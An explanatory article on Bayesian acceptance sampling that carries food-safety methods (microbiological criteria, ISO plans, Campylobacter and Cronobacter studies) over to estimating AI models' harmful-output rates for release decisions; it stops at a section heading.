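# Bayesian acceptance sampling for AI release decisions: from food-safety batches to rates of harmful output

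## Deciding on a whole batch from a sample

Acceptance sampling is a method for deciding whether to accept a whole batch of goods after testing a small part of it. Food inspectors use it to look for bacteria, since the tests use up the food. A company about to release an AI language model, a program that answers written prompts, faces a similar problem. Its staff can test the model on a few thousand prompts, but the public will send it prompts that nobody tried. Both the inspectors and the company need to know what they can conclude from a limited test about the food or responses they did not test. The methods for doing this are older and better developed in food inspection, which is also the source of most of the vocabulary.

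### Batches, criteria and sampling plans

A batch (or lot) is a defined quantity of product that an inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005* (2005), the products in a batch must also come from one process under practically identical circumstances, in one place and within one production period. This uniformity justifies drawing conclusions about the whole batch from a few tested items. If half of a consignment came off a dirty machine and half off a clean one, an inspector who tested five packets from the clean half would learn nothing about the other. For goods that vary in this way, the *Proposed Draft General Guidelines on Sampling* from Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards body, suggests dividing the lot into more uniform parts and sampling each part at random.

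The inspector wants to know the prevalence, the share of items in the batch that are contaminated or defective, but can't observe it directly. Instead, the inspector takes a sample and applies a rule to the results. In food safety, such a rule is a microbiological criterion, which inspectors use to judge a batch or a process by a sampling plan and a limit. Under the plan (n, c, m), the inspector tests n items and accepts the batch if at most c of them exceed the limit m.

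Suppose an inspector draws five items at random (n = 5), and the batch passes if at most one (c = 1) has more than 1,000 colony-forming units per gram (m = 1,000). A colony-forming unit is roughly one living bacterium able to multiply. If the laboratory counts 40, 300, 90, 2,500 and 10, the batch passes because only one count is over the limit. It would fail if the second count were 1,200 instead of 300. A count of 900,000 would be treated the same as 2,500, though some plans add a second, higher limit that no item may exceed. For pathogens, the laboratory usually tests only for presence or absence, and c is usually zero, as Dahms explains in *Microbiological sampling plans* (2004).

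Ranta, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian approach to the evaluation of risk-based microbiological criteria for Campylobacter*, studied criteria for chicken meat. The EU's Campylobacter rule for chicken carcasses sets a limit of 1,000 per gram and uses 50 pooled samples from ten successive sampling sessions. As of 2020, up to 15 of the 50 could exceed the limit, according to *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report*, and the Commission intended to tighten the rule further in 2025. The rule applies to the slaughterhouse's process over time, and a firm that breaks it has to correct its procedures.

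### The probability that a batch passes

Suppose that a share p of the items in a batch exceed the limit. Each item the inspector draws at random then has probability p of being over. The probability that k particular items are over and the other n − k are not is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(n, k) ways to choose which k items those are. The inspector accepts whenever k is c or less, so the probability of acceptance is a sum:

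P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, over k = 0, 1, …, c

This is the binomial formula that underlies plans of this type in Codex Alimentarius' *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*. With c = 0, only its first term remains, (1 − p)ⁿ. For five items, the probability of acceptance is then 0.99⁵, or 95%, at a prevalence of 1%, and 0.8⁵, or 33%, at 20%. Allowing one item over the limit adds a second term, which at 20% prevalence is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ and raises the probability of acceptance to 74%.

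The formula does not include the size of the batch. Five randomly chosen packets are as informative about a batch of a million as about a batch of ten thousand, provided that the sample is a small fraction of the batch. Codex Alimentarius sets the limit at about a tenth. When the sample is a larger fraction of the batch, each packet drawn noticeably changes the makeup of what remains, so statisticians replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric, which accounts for the packets already removed. Codex Alimentarius still recommends larger samples for larger batches, because wrongly accepting a larger batch puts more bad items on the market.

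A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the probability of accepting a batch against prevalence. It starts at 100% when prevalence is zero and falls as prevalence rises. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the highest tolerable prevalence and then drop straight to zero. Real curves slope, so a plan will sometimes reject a tolerable batch or accept an intolerable one. The table gives points on four of these curves.

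| Prevalence | n = 5, c = 0 | n = 5, c = 1 | n = 20, c = 0 | n = 60, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99.9% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 98% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | 92% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 74% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Dahms points out that testing more items makes the curve steeper, while lowering c mainly shifts it towards stricter acceptance. In the top row, an inspector who demands 60 clean items rejects nearly half of the batches with a prevalence of only 1%. To catch more bad batches without rejecting more good ones, the designer of a plan has to raise n and c together. Codex Alimentarius compares n = 5, c = 0 with n = 50, c = 3 for a lot of 8,500 items of milk. At a prevalence of 2.5%, the larger plan accepts 96% of lots and the smaller one 88%. At 12.9%, the larger plan accepts 10% and the smaller one 50%.

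### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

Classical statisticians summarise a plan by two points on its curve. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a batch of a stated bad quality, and the producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch of a stated good quality. Each risk is meaningful only alongside its stated quality. Common choices are 10% for the consumer's risk and 5% for the producer's. Once the two parties agree on both risks and both qualities, they can calculate the plan.

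Codex Alimentarius works through a dispute over milk powder that had turned brown. The customer could still use a lot if no more than 20% of the powder was discoloured, and the manufacturer wanted lots with 10% discoloured to pass most of the time. At the usual risks of rejecting a good lot or accepting a bad one, that takes 109 samples, of which up to 16 may be brown. For any product, the closer the two percentages are, the more samples it takes to tell them apart. Here, 38 samples would have been enough if the manufacturer had only wanted lots with 5% discoloured to pass most of the time, but 15% would have required 500.

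The plan n = 5, c = 1 is also one of the ready-made plans from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). If 58.4% of the items in a batch are over the limit, the plan still has a 10% chance of passing it (the consumer's risk). That is tolerable only if the limit, m, is well below the level at which the food becomes unsafe. A test for the presence of a pathogen has no such margin, so Codex Alimentarius advises against even n = 5, c = 0 for pathogens. Its Salmonella criterion for powdered infant formula requires 60 clean samples of 25 grams each.

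Where c is zero, the designer usually fixes only the consumer's risk. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to that risk and solving for n gives n = log(risk) / log(1 − p). For a 5% risk, n is about 60 at a prevalence of 5% and about 300 at a prevalence of 1%. The required sample size grows roughly in inverse proportion to the tolerated prevalence, and no sample size guarantees that the remaining items are clean. Ricci, Allende and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the requirements for the development of microbiological criteria*, therefore prefer preventive control of the whole production chain to relying solely on tests of the final product.

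### What a pass means

The consumer's risk is the probability that a bad batch passes. A buyer whose batch has passed needs the probability that the batch is bad. Even if a bad batch would probably fail, a batch that passed is not necessarily likely to be good.

Suppose every batch is either good, with a prevalence of 1%, or bad, with a prevalence of 20%, and the inspector uses n = 5, c = 0. Good batches pass 95% of the time and bad ones 33%. The inspector applies this plan to two producers, so the consumer's risk is the same for both. The careful producer makes 1,000 batches, of which 50 are bad. About 903 good batches and 16 bad ones pass, so fewer than 2% of the batches that reach the shops are bad. The careless producer also makes 1,000 batches, but 900 are bad. About 95 good batches and 295 bad ones pass, so about three quarters of the batches that reach the shops are bad.

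Bayes' rule is the formula for turning the first kind of probability into the second. With the vertical bar standing for "given that", it reads:

P(bad | pass) = P(pass | bad) × P(bad) / P(pass)

For the careless producer, P(pass | bad) is 0.33, P(bad) is 0.90, and P(pass), the share of all batches that pass, is 0.39. The probability that a passed batch is bad is therefore 0.33 × 0.90 / 0.39 = 0.76. Of the three inputs, only P(pass | bad) can be read directly from the operating characteristic curve. P(bad) depends on the producer, and P(pass) depends on both the curve and the producer.

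In Bayesian statistics, P(bad) is called the prior and P(bad | pass) the posterior. More generally, a prior is a probability distribution over an unknown rate before seeing the test data, and a posterior is the distribution after updating on the data. The example allowed only two prevalences, but a real prevalence can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, so the prior has to spread its probability over that whole range. Simple formulas exist for updating such a prior.

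Codex Alimentarius calls the Bayesian approach the more pragmatic one because it starts from something known. An inspector knows whether a batch passed but never knows its true prevalence. However, the inspector does not know the prior either. Past inspections can provide one for a regular supplier, but someone has to choose one for a new supplier, and the choice can matter a good deal when the sample is small.

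Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive*, show how much the two kinds of risk can differ. They examined an ISO standard whose plans aim at a classical consumer's risk of about 10%. For a lot of 90 items, one plan requires a sample of 50 with none defective. If testing destroys the items, 40 remain, and a requirement that fewer than 2% of those be defective means that none may be. Using a prior that makes every possible number of defective items equally likely, they found a 44% probability that the remaining 40 include at least one defective item. Much of the difference comes from the small lot, and for large lots their sample sizes are close to ISO's. The producer's record can matter whatever the lot size, since the example of the careful and careless producers did not depend on how many items a batch contained.

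### Model responses in place of food items

For a language model, the counterpart of prevalence is the harmful-output rate, the probability that a response is harmful when its prompt comes from a stated distribution. The distribution must be stated because a model may have one rate on homework questions and another on questions about poisons. The counterpart of a microbiological criterion is a release gate, a rule fixed in advance that determines which test results allow a model to be released. "Release if at most c of n test responses are harmful" is a gate that uses an attributes plan. The rule is fixed in advance because a developer who chooses c after seeing the results can always choose a value that the model meets. The batch has no exact counterpart, because an inspector's batch is finite and already exists, while a model keeps producing responses for as long as people use it.

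A harmful-output rate of one in a million is almost negligible for a single user, but a service that answers ten million prompts a day at that rate will produce about ten harmful responses daily, or some 3,650 a year. An ordinary test with 10,000 prompts has a 99% probability of finding no harmful responses. Under the formula for plans with c = 0, a developer who wants a consumer's risk of 5% at this rate needs about three million test responses, all harmless.

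The same arithmetic applies to food testing. In Food Safety Magazine, Eric Wilhelmsen supposed that consumers would accept a one-in-a-million chance of illness from a serving of ready-to-eat salad. To reject 95% of lots at that level, a processor would have to test about 1,500 samples of 300 grams from each lot, nearly 1,000 pounds of salad, and accept the lot only if no sample contained a pathogen. Wilhelmsen considered this impractical and wrote that such arguments had led most of the food industry to switch from lot acceptance to controlling the production process.

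The figure is 1,500 rather than three million partly because Wilhelmsen assumed that a single bacterium in a serving makes someone ill only once in a thousand times. The laboratory could therefore look for contamination, which is a thousand times more common than the illness, and each sample held two servings. A developer measuring a harmful-output rate has to look for the harmful response itself, and one who tests responses one at a time cannot reduce the number of tests in either of these ways. But the developer can rely on one round of tests for months, as long as the company leaves the model unchanged, whereas salad arrives in new lots every day and each lot would need its own 1,500 samples.

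## What a test result says about the underlying rate

Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 test prompts and none of the responses is harmful. The harmful-output rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. If the rate were one in 5,000, a test of this length would still produce no harmful responses more than half the time. The developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each rate is after such a result. The last section applied the rule to two possible prevalences, and it works the same way for a rate that can take any value between 0 and 1.

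### Updating a beta distribution

The usual prior for an unknown rate p is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Its density, the relative weight of each value of p, is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). When a and b are both 1, the exponents are zero, so every rate has the same weight (the uniform prior). A small a with a large b concentrates the weight on low rates.

If the rate is p, the probability of k failures in n independent trials is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the prior by this probability:

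pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

The right-hand side has the form of another beta distribution, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The analyst adds the failures to a and the successes to b. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) list this convenience and the variety of shapes that two parameters can produce among the reasons the beta distribution has become the preferred prior for proportions. The update assumes that the trials are independent, which may not hold for responses to similar prompts.

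### No failures in 3,000 trials

With a uniform prior, 3,000 clean responses give the posterior Beta(1, 3001), whose mean is 1/3,002, or about 0.00033. The probability that the rate exceeds x is (1 − x)³⁰⁰¹. For x = 0.001 this is about 5%, so the developer can be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000. The most likely rate is zero, but the mean is higher because all other possible rates are above zero.

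Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. The same test gives Beta(0.5, 3000.5), with a mean of 0.00017 and a 95% bound of about 0.00064. Statisticians use both priors to represent a lack of prior knowledge, yet the two posterior means differ by a factor of two.

If one of the 3,000 responses were harmful, the uniform prior would give a posterior of Beta(2, 3000). The mean would double to 0.00067, and the probability that the rate is below one in 1,000 would drop from 95% to 80%. The developer would need about 1,740 more responses, all harmless, to get back to 95%.

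### The chance of another clean run

A developer may care less about the rate itself than about whether the next N responses will all be harmless. At a known rate p, the probability of that is (1 − p)ᴺ. Since p is unknown, the developer averages this over the posterior, whose density after n clean trials and a uniform prior is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ:

P(no failure in N more trials) = ∫ (1 − p)ᴺ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

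Integrating over harmful-response rates from 0 to 1 gives the probability that the next N responses will all be harmless after a test of n responses found no harmful ones. For n = N = 3,000, that probability is 3,001/6,001, or about 50%. For the next 30,000 responses, it is 9%. For a service that answers ten million prompts a day, the probability of one day without a harmful response is 0.03%.

If the developer knew that the rate was exactly 0.00033, the chance of a second clean run of 3,000 would be 37%. The chance is 50% instead because the true rate may be well below the mean, which would make a clean run almost certain. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on such low rates and gives 71%.

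The formula also applies to a finite batch. If an inspector tests n items from a lot of N and all are sound, the probability that the whole lot is sound is (n + 1)/(N + 1) under a uniform prior, where N now includes the tested items. If the inspector tests 50 items from a lot of 90, this is 51/91, or 56%. The remaining 44% is the risk that Bernburg and Klauenberg calculated.

Govindaraju and Jones (2008), in *Partially specified prior*, considered a uniform prior too pessimistic for ordinary manufacturing. One ISO plan tests 125 items from a lot of 3,200 and accepts the lot if none is defective. Under a uniform prior, the probability that an accepted lot has no defects is only 3.9%. They proposed a prior that describes good lots only, in which each item has a 0.05% chance of being defective, and this raised the probability to 21.5%. That figure is 0.9995³⁰⁷⁵, the chance that the 3,075 untested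 items from a good lot are all sound, so it assumes the accepted lot is good. That assumption would be wrong for the careless producer in the last section, three quarters of whose passing batches were bad.

### Conformance probability and the ISO plans

In 2012 the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published JCGM 106, a guide to deciding whether an item meets a specification when its measurement is uncertain. Its central quantity is the conformance probability, the posterior probability that the true value lies within the permitted range. Göb and colleagues applied the idea to whole lots, treating the share of defective items as the true value and the sample as an uncertain measurement of it. The conformance probability is then the probability, under a beta posterior, that the share is at or below the limit. If none of 3,000 sampled responses is harmful, a uniform prior and a limit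 of 0.001 give a conformance probability of 95%.

JCGM 106 defines the specific consumer's risk as the probability that an accepted lot does not conform, and the global consumer's risk as the probability that a lot does not conform and is accepted. Of the careless producer's 1,000 batches, 295 did not conform but passed, so the global risk was about 30%. The specific risk was 76%.

Göb and colleagues see the classical and Bayesian risks as complementary. They call the classical risk useless during inspection, when the true quality is unknown. They consider it useful for designing a plan, because buyers and sellers know which quality levels matter to them. They also argue that it makes no sense to design a plan around the specific risk, since no business cares about a particular number of defects in a sample.

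All three nevertheless belong to a larger group that did design plans this way. In *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability*, Uhlig, Colson and colleagues (2024) let the customer state a prior, a limit and a tolerable risk, and then find the smallest sample that meets the limit within that risk. In their example, the customer wants to be 95% sure that no more than 10% of a lot is defective. The customer's prior is Beta(1, 9), which is what a uniform prior becomes after eight clean items. Nineteen more clean items would fall just short of 95%, but twenty give Beta(1, 29) and a conformance probability of 1 − 0.9²⁹, or 95.3%.

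The producer knows the factory better and starts from Beta(1, 26). Three clean items then lead to the same Beta(1, 29), so the producer's more favourable prior replaces 17 tests. Uhlig and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate, and they think the customer may legitimately insist on 20 tests if the producer cannot support the optimistic prior with monitoring data or past inspections. With the 20-test plan, there is a 32% chance under the customer's own prior that the lot is acceptable but fails. Reducing that chance to below 20% requires testing 80 items and allowing up to four defects.

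The classical and Bayesian approaches can give similar results. Under an ISO plan that tests 80 items and allows no defects, a lot with 2.84% defective has a 10% chance of being accepted. Using a uniform prior, Uhlig and colleagues found a specific risk of 10% that the defective share exceeds 2.81%. The figures are close because the classical calculation uses (1 − x)ⁿ and the Bayesian one uses (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, where x is the defective share and n is the number of items tested. The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as one extra defect-free item, which matters more in a small sample. With only two items, the figures are 68% and 54%.

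The gap is much larger when a plan allows defects and the lot barely passes. ISO 2859-1, a standard for continuing series of lots, indexes its plans by the highest defect rate considered tolerable. For a lot of 1,200 and a tolerable level of 1%, it prescribes testing 80 items and accepting the lot if no more than two are defective. If the inspector finds two, the lot passes although 2.5% of the sample is defective. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the true share exceeds 1% is then about 95%. Göb and colleagues found risks close to 100% for lots that barely passed some of the plans with higher tolerable levels. Those plans are meant mainly to ensure that lots at the tolerable level usually pass, so a pass is weak evidence that a lot is within that level.

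Small lots and destructive tests raise a different problem. The remainder contains the lot's defective items minus those the inspector found, so its quality depends on the test result. Bernburg and Klauenberg therefore could not use the usual hypergeometric formula to calculate a classical consumer's risk for the remainder, and they designed Bayesian plans instead. These plans limit the risk to 10% for a remainder with 2% or more defective. Bernburg and Klauenberg found no workable plan for lots of fewer than 50 items. For lots of 50 to 98 items, the inspector has to test all but five, so a lot of 90 would lose 85 items instead of the 50 that the ISO standard requires. For lots of 501 to 1,200 items, 132 tests are enough.

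### Clean samples of powdered food

A model's untested responses always far outnumber its tested ones, so powdered infant formula is a closer comparison than a lot of 90 items. EU rules require thirty 10-gram samples from each batch to be free of Cronobacter, a bacterium that can kill newborns. *A Bayesian approach to estimating the uncertainty in the distribution of Cronobacter* (von Westerholt, Gonzales-Barron and Butler, 2016) calculates how many clusters of the bacterium a tonne of powder might contain after passing this test. It assumes that the clusters are randomly spread and uses a uniform prior over all possible numbers of clusters.

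When all thirty samples tested negative, the most likely number of clusters per tonne was zero, but there was a 10% probability of more than 7,675. The samples together weigh only 300 grams, which at that concentration would contain 2.3 clusters on average and none about one time in ten. The number exceeded with 10% probability fell to 2,558 with ninety negative samples and rose to 12,966 when one of the original thirty was positive.

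Much of this uncertainty comes from the uniform prior, which gives a million clusters per tonne the same initial weight as ten. Two United Nations agencies estimated concentrations of 6 to 1,620 per tonne, using 29 studies that had found the bacterium in infant formula. Yet under the uniform prior, a tonne that has passed the test still has about a 62% probability of containing more than 1,620 clusters. Von Westerholt and colleagues themselves describe this prior as probably too conservative.

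Later negative results do little to offset a positive one. In *A Bayesian estimation of the concentration of microbial organisms in powdered foods* (2020), von Westerholt and Butler modelled a batch in which one of the first samples tested positive and the firm then tested again. Even many negative retests changed the estimated concentration only slightly.

### Where a prior comes from

Göb and colleagues recommend estimating a and b from past samples of the same process, or from structured interviews with experts if such data are lacking. A producer that has made hundreds of batches on one line may have plenty of data. The simplest approach is to use each batch's posterior as the prior for the next batch, but this can soon make the tests almost pointless.

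*Bayesian Framework for Acceptance Sampling* (Uhlig, Colson and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly this happens. The customer above needed 20 clean items from the first lot to be 95% sure that no more than 10% of it was defective. After that lot passed, the customer needed only one item from the second lot and one from the third. A lot with 30% of its items defective would pass a one-item test 70% of the time.

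To remedy this, they give old data less weight by multiplying both a and b by e^(−t/d) before each inspection, where t is the time since the last inspection and d is a constant, often between six and twelve months. They call d a half-life, although only 37% of the weight is left after time d. With d set to 350 days and an inspection every 175 days, the first three inspections required 16, 3 and 2 items, and each later inspection up to the tenth required one.

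By then the posterior was Beta(0.01, 2.82), which carries less weight than three tests. One item was still enough because the fading had shrunk *a* as well as *b*, and a beta distribution with *a* close to zero puts nearly all its probability on rates close to zero. The fading had weakened the cautious original prior along with the data. An inspector can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance, and Uhlig and colleagues give formulas for finding a size that keeps the weight of past data at a chosen level.

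Fading does not help if quality varies randomly from lot to lot, and Uhlig and colleagues say their procedure is unsuitable in that case. When von Westerholt and colleagues studied infant formula, two clean batches in a row sharply narrowed their estimate, but only on the assumption that both came from an unchanging population, whereas sampling theory normally treats each batch as independent. They advise extreme caution about repeating the update many times. When batches differ, past results are better evidence of how much rates vary between batches than of the next batch's rate.

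An AI developer is in a weaker position than either producer. It may have released only three or four earlier models, with different training data and safety training. That is too few to show how widely harmful-output rates vary, and the next model may differ from all of them. The earlier models' rates may still help forecast the new model's rate, but pooling their test results with the new model's would treat all the models as one batch.

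### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that people who choose a complete prior for convenience usually assume more than they know. An engineer may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", but many different distributions fit that statement. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, gives the least favourable answer from all the priors that fit the stated beliefs.

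They illustrated it with self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims for a rate ε one hundred times lower and has confidence θ, before any road tests, that it has succeeded. It now wants to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, meaning that their rate is no higher than the human rate p. After n miles without a fatality, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It has probability θ at ε, the highest rate that meets the company's goal, and probability 1 − θ just above p, the lowest rate at which the claim is false. These two rates are the hardest to tell apart with a clean record. Bayes' rule then gives:

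confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To be 95% confident, the company needs 69 million fatality-free miles if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%. The classical calculation, used in a well-known RAND Corporation study, requires 275 million. A conservative method can therefore require less testing than a classical one, if someone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from a simple backup safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means. Without further beliefs, no amount of driving would support a claim that the rate is lower than ε.

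The method requires many more miles after a fatality. In an example with one death, a stricter safety target and θ at 90%, it required 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The company's belief that its goal was met allows for rates much lower than ε, and the worst prior now puts the 90% on the lowest rate the company considers possible, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Even one death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so under this prior the death is strong evidence that the goal was not met.

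Zhao and colleagues also asked how far tests of one version can support claims about the next, which matters to any developer who retrains a model. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the company is certain that version B is no worse, all of A's miles count toward B, which needs no tests. If it is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles of its own. If it is 80% sure, B needs about 170 million, more than A needed starting from zero miles. They explain that the calculation for A started from a strong belief about A's safety, while the only belief about B concerns how it compares with A.

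The worst prior depends on the purpose. The prior that minimises confidence in a bound differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues showed that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to the chance of another clean run. Under a uniform prior, software that has handled 4,602 demands without failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46, since 4,603/4,649 is 0.99. They then kept only the uniform prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between that and a second cut-off, and above the second cut-off. Under the worst prior with those three probabilities, the software needed between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean demands for the same 99% chance,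 depending on the cut-off. For runs of 500 or 1,000 future demands, with correspondingly lower required probabilities, up to 52,000 were needed.

Most of the apparent confidence under the uniform prior thus comes from its smooth shape between the cut-offs. But when the second cut-off is one in 10,000, the worst prior puts 99.99% of its probability on a single failure rate of about one in 4,200. Few engineers would believe such a prior, and an engineer who could rule it out with evidence would need fewer tests.

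If the second cut-off is above about two in 10,000, then after one failure, no number of later successes can prove the claim of a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as a sign that the stated beliefs were too weak to support the claim. They warn that their calculations assume independent demands, and that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

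### When the prior decides the verdict

Critics of Bayesian methods object that when failures are rare, the prior decides the result and the test only makes it look more credible. We can check this objection using the 3,000 clean responses. The table shows how confident a developer could be, under different priors, that the harmful-output rate is below one in 1,000, and how many clean responses would be enough for 95% confidence. The last three rows apply the two-rate formula to a developer who believes, with varying confidence, that the rate is at most one in 10,000.

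| Prior belief | Confidence after 3,000 clean responses | Clean responses needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | about 2,990 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 98.6% | about 1,920 |
| 90% sure of at most 1 in 10,000, worst case | 99.3% | about 830 |
| 50% sure of at most 1 in 10,000, worst case | 94% | about 3,270 |
| 10% sure of at most 1 in 10,000, worst case | 62% | about 5,710 |

The objection is partly right. If the developer requires 95% confidence for release, the same test results pass under some of these priors and fail under others, and the 95% threshold itself needs a justification. But the test still matters, because it raised the confidence of the sceptic in the last row from 10% to 62%, and 2,710 more clean responses would raise it to 95%.

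The prior matters far more for stricter claims. After the same 3,000 responses, the probability that the rate is below one in 10,000 is 26% under the uniform prior and 56% under the Jeffreys prior. The probability that it is below one in a million is 0.3% under the uniform prior and 6% under the Jeffreys prior, a twentyfold difference, although both priors are meant to represent ignorance.

A clean run of 3,000 can distinguish some rates but not others. It is 15 times as likely at a rate of one in 10,000 as at one in 1,000, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 15, whatever they were before. It multiplies the odds in favour of one in a million over one in 100,000 by only 1.03, because both rates would almost always produce a clean run. The developer's opinion about which of those two rates is correct should therefore hardly change.

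A classical plan also has this problem, because its bound after a clean run is nearly the same as the one from a uniform prior. It also does not give the probability that the model is bad. A developer who claims a rate of one in a million after 3,000 clean responses is relying almost entirely on other evidence, and a reviewer should ask what that evidence is.

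## The risk that remains after a batch is accepted

An inspector who has records from many batches can estimate the prior instead of guessing it. Ranta and colleagues did this for Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes gut disease, in Swedish chicken. They estimated how contamination varies from batch to batch, then calculated how much a pass lowers the chance that a serving from the batch makes someone ill.

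Under the main rule in the study, a batch passes if no more than one of five sampled carcasses exceeds 1,000 colony-forming units per gram (n = 5, c = 1, m = 1,000). Ranta and colleagues assumed that inspectors would apply this rule to every batch, although the EU's own rule judges the process rather than single batches. The counts alone determine whether a batch passes. They used posterior risk, the probability of illness given all the data, only to compare this rule with other count rules.

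### Two sets of carcasses

A batch in the study was one flock, usually of more than 10,000 birds. The national figures came from Lindblad and colleagues, who tested one chilled carcass from each of 617 batches between September 2002 and August 2003 and found countable bacteria on 88. The ten slaughterhouses they sampled handled 99.9% of Swedish production, so the survey gives a good estimate of how many batches are contaminated. But one carcass per batch can't show how much the contaminated batches differ from each other. If one carcass has 100 bacteria per gram and the next has 10,000, the second flock may be dirtier throughout, or both flocks may contain the same mix of lightly and heavily contaminated birds.

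Hansson and colleagues tested 5 to 25 carcasses from each of 20 batches between July and October 2006. These batches came from producers who often delivered contaminated birds, and all 20 were contaminated. On average, 98% of the tested carcasses in a batch carried the bacterium. The results show how carcasses vary within a contaminated batch, but not how common such batches are in Sweden.

Ranta and colleagues combined the two data sets in a hierarchical model, which describes differences between batches and differences within them by separate probability distributions:

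- A batch is contaminated with probability q.
- In contaminated batch j, a share pⱼ of the carcasses carries the bacterium, and pⱼ follows a Beta(α, 2) distribution.
- The logarithm (base 10) of the concentration on a contaminated carcass follows a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σ_w. The batch means μⱼ themselves follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_b.

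The combined data put q at 15%, with a 95% probability that it lies between 12% and 18%. The estimate of α was 85, which means about 98% of the carcasses in a contaminated batch carry the bacterium. The average log concentration was 2.4, or about 250 bacteria per gram. The standard deviation was 0.66 between batches and 0.74 within them. A contaminated batch one standard deviation above the average therefore has about 4.6 times the typical concentration.

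Differences within batches made up 55% of the total variance in log concentration, with a 95% interval from 43% to 68%. From the one-carcass survey alone, the interval ran from 0.15% to 100%, so an analyst with only those 617 results could not have told whether the contaminated batches were all alike or very different. The benefit of a sampling plan depends heavily on how much the batches differ.

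### From a carcass to an illness

For the steps between the slaughterhouse and the patient, Ranta and colleagues used an existing model from *Risk based microbiological criteria for Campylobacter in broiler meat* (Nauta, Sanaa and Havelaar, 2012). The model follows a cook who handles raw chicken while preparing a salad and estimates how many bacteria end up in the meal. *Establishment of Risk based microbiological criteria in the Nordic countries* (Nauta, 2013) lists the model's components.

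If a carcass has 1,000 bacteria per gram of skin, the model assumes a tenth of that concentration on the meat, so an average serving of 189 grams carries about 19,000 bacteria. The share that reaches the salad comes from an observational study of volunteers in the kitchen. In the worst of 55 measurements, about one bacterium in 170 reached the salad, which would put about 110 in this one. The median was about one in 48,000, and at that rate most such salads would contain none.

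A dose-response model then converts the number of bacteria eaten, d, into a probability of illness:

P(ill | d) = 0.33 × [1 − Γ(a + b)Γ(b + d) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + d))], with a = 0.145 and b = 7.59

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of d bacteria causes an infection, if the chance per bacterium follows a Beta(a, b) distribution. It equals one minus the probability that none of them does, which has the same formula as the probability of d harmless responses in a row in the last section. The factor 0.33 is the chance that an infected person becomes ill. The probability of illness is 0.6% for one bacterium, 4% for ten, 11% for a hundred and 17% for a thousand.

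The risk from a batch is the average of this probability over all its servings, and it's zero for an uncontaminated batch. The batch's true state and the national parameters are uncertain, so Ranta and colleagues also averaged over many plausible sets of their values, drawn from the posterior.

The absolute risk estimates deserve little trust. In an early version of the analysis, an appendix to Nauta's report, Ranta and Tuominen put the risk at about 0.3% per serving and warned readers not to take the figure literally. The serving sizes came from young Danish men, and the kitchen study covered a single type of meal. A ratio of two risks is less sensitive to such assumptions because they affect both risks, but it still depends on them. Ranta and Tuominen point out that in a country with perfect kitchen hygiene, no bacteria would reach the plate, and a test at the slaughterhouse would provide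 no information about illness.

### A pass as evidence

Under the main rule, a Swedish batch has a 95% probability of passing. Of 1,000 batches, about 150 are contaminated and about 50 fail. All 50 are contaminated, since the model allows no false positives. That leaves about 100 contaminated batches among the 950 that pass. Knowing that a batch passed therefore lowers its probability of contamination from 15% to about 10%.

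A fall from 15% to 10% would by itself cut the risk of illness by only about a third. Ranta and colleagues found that the risk fell by about 60%, because the contaminated batches that pass also have fewer bacteria. They typically contain about 110 bacteria per gram, compared with 230 for contaminated batches in general and 910 for batches that fail.

We can separate the two effects using the appendix to Nauta's report. In that version, a pass reduced the probability of contamination from 15% to 11%, and a contaminated batch that had passed was half as risky as a contaminated batch of unknown status. Multiplying 0.11/0.15 by 0.5 gives the relative risk of a batch that passed, 0.37. The batches that failed were 13.9 times as risky as the average, so although they made up only 4.3% of all batches, they would have caused about 60% of the illness.

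### Stricter and looser rules

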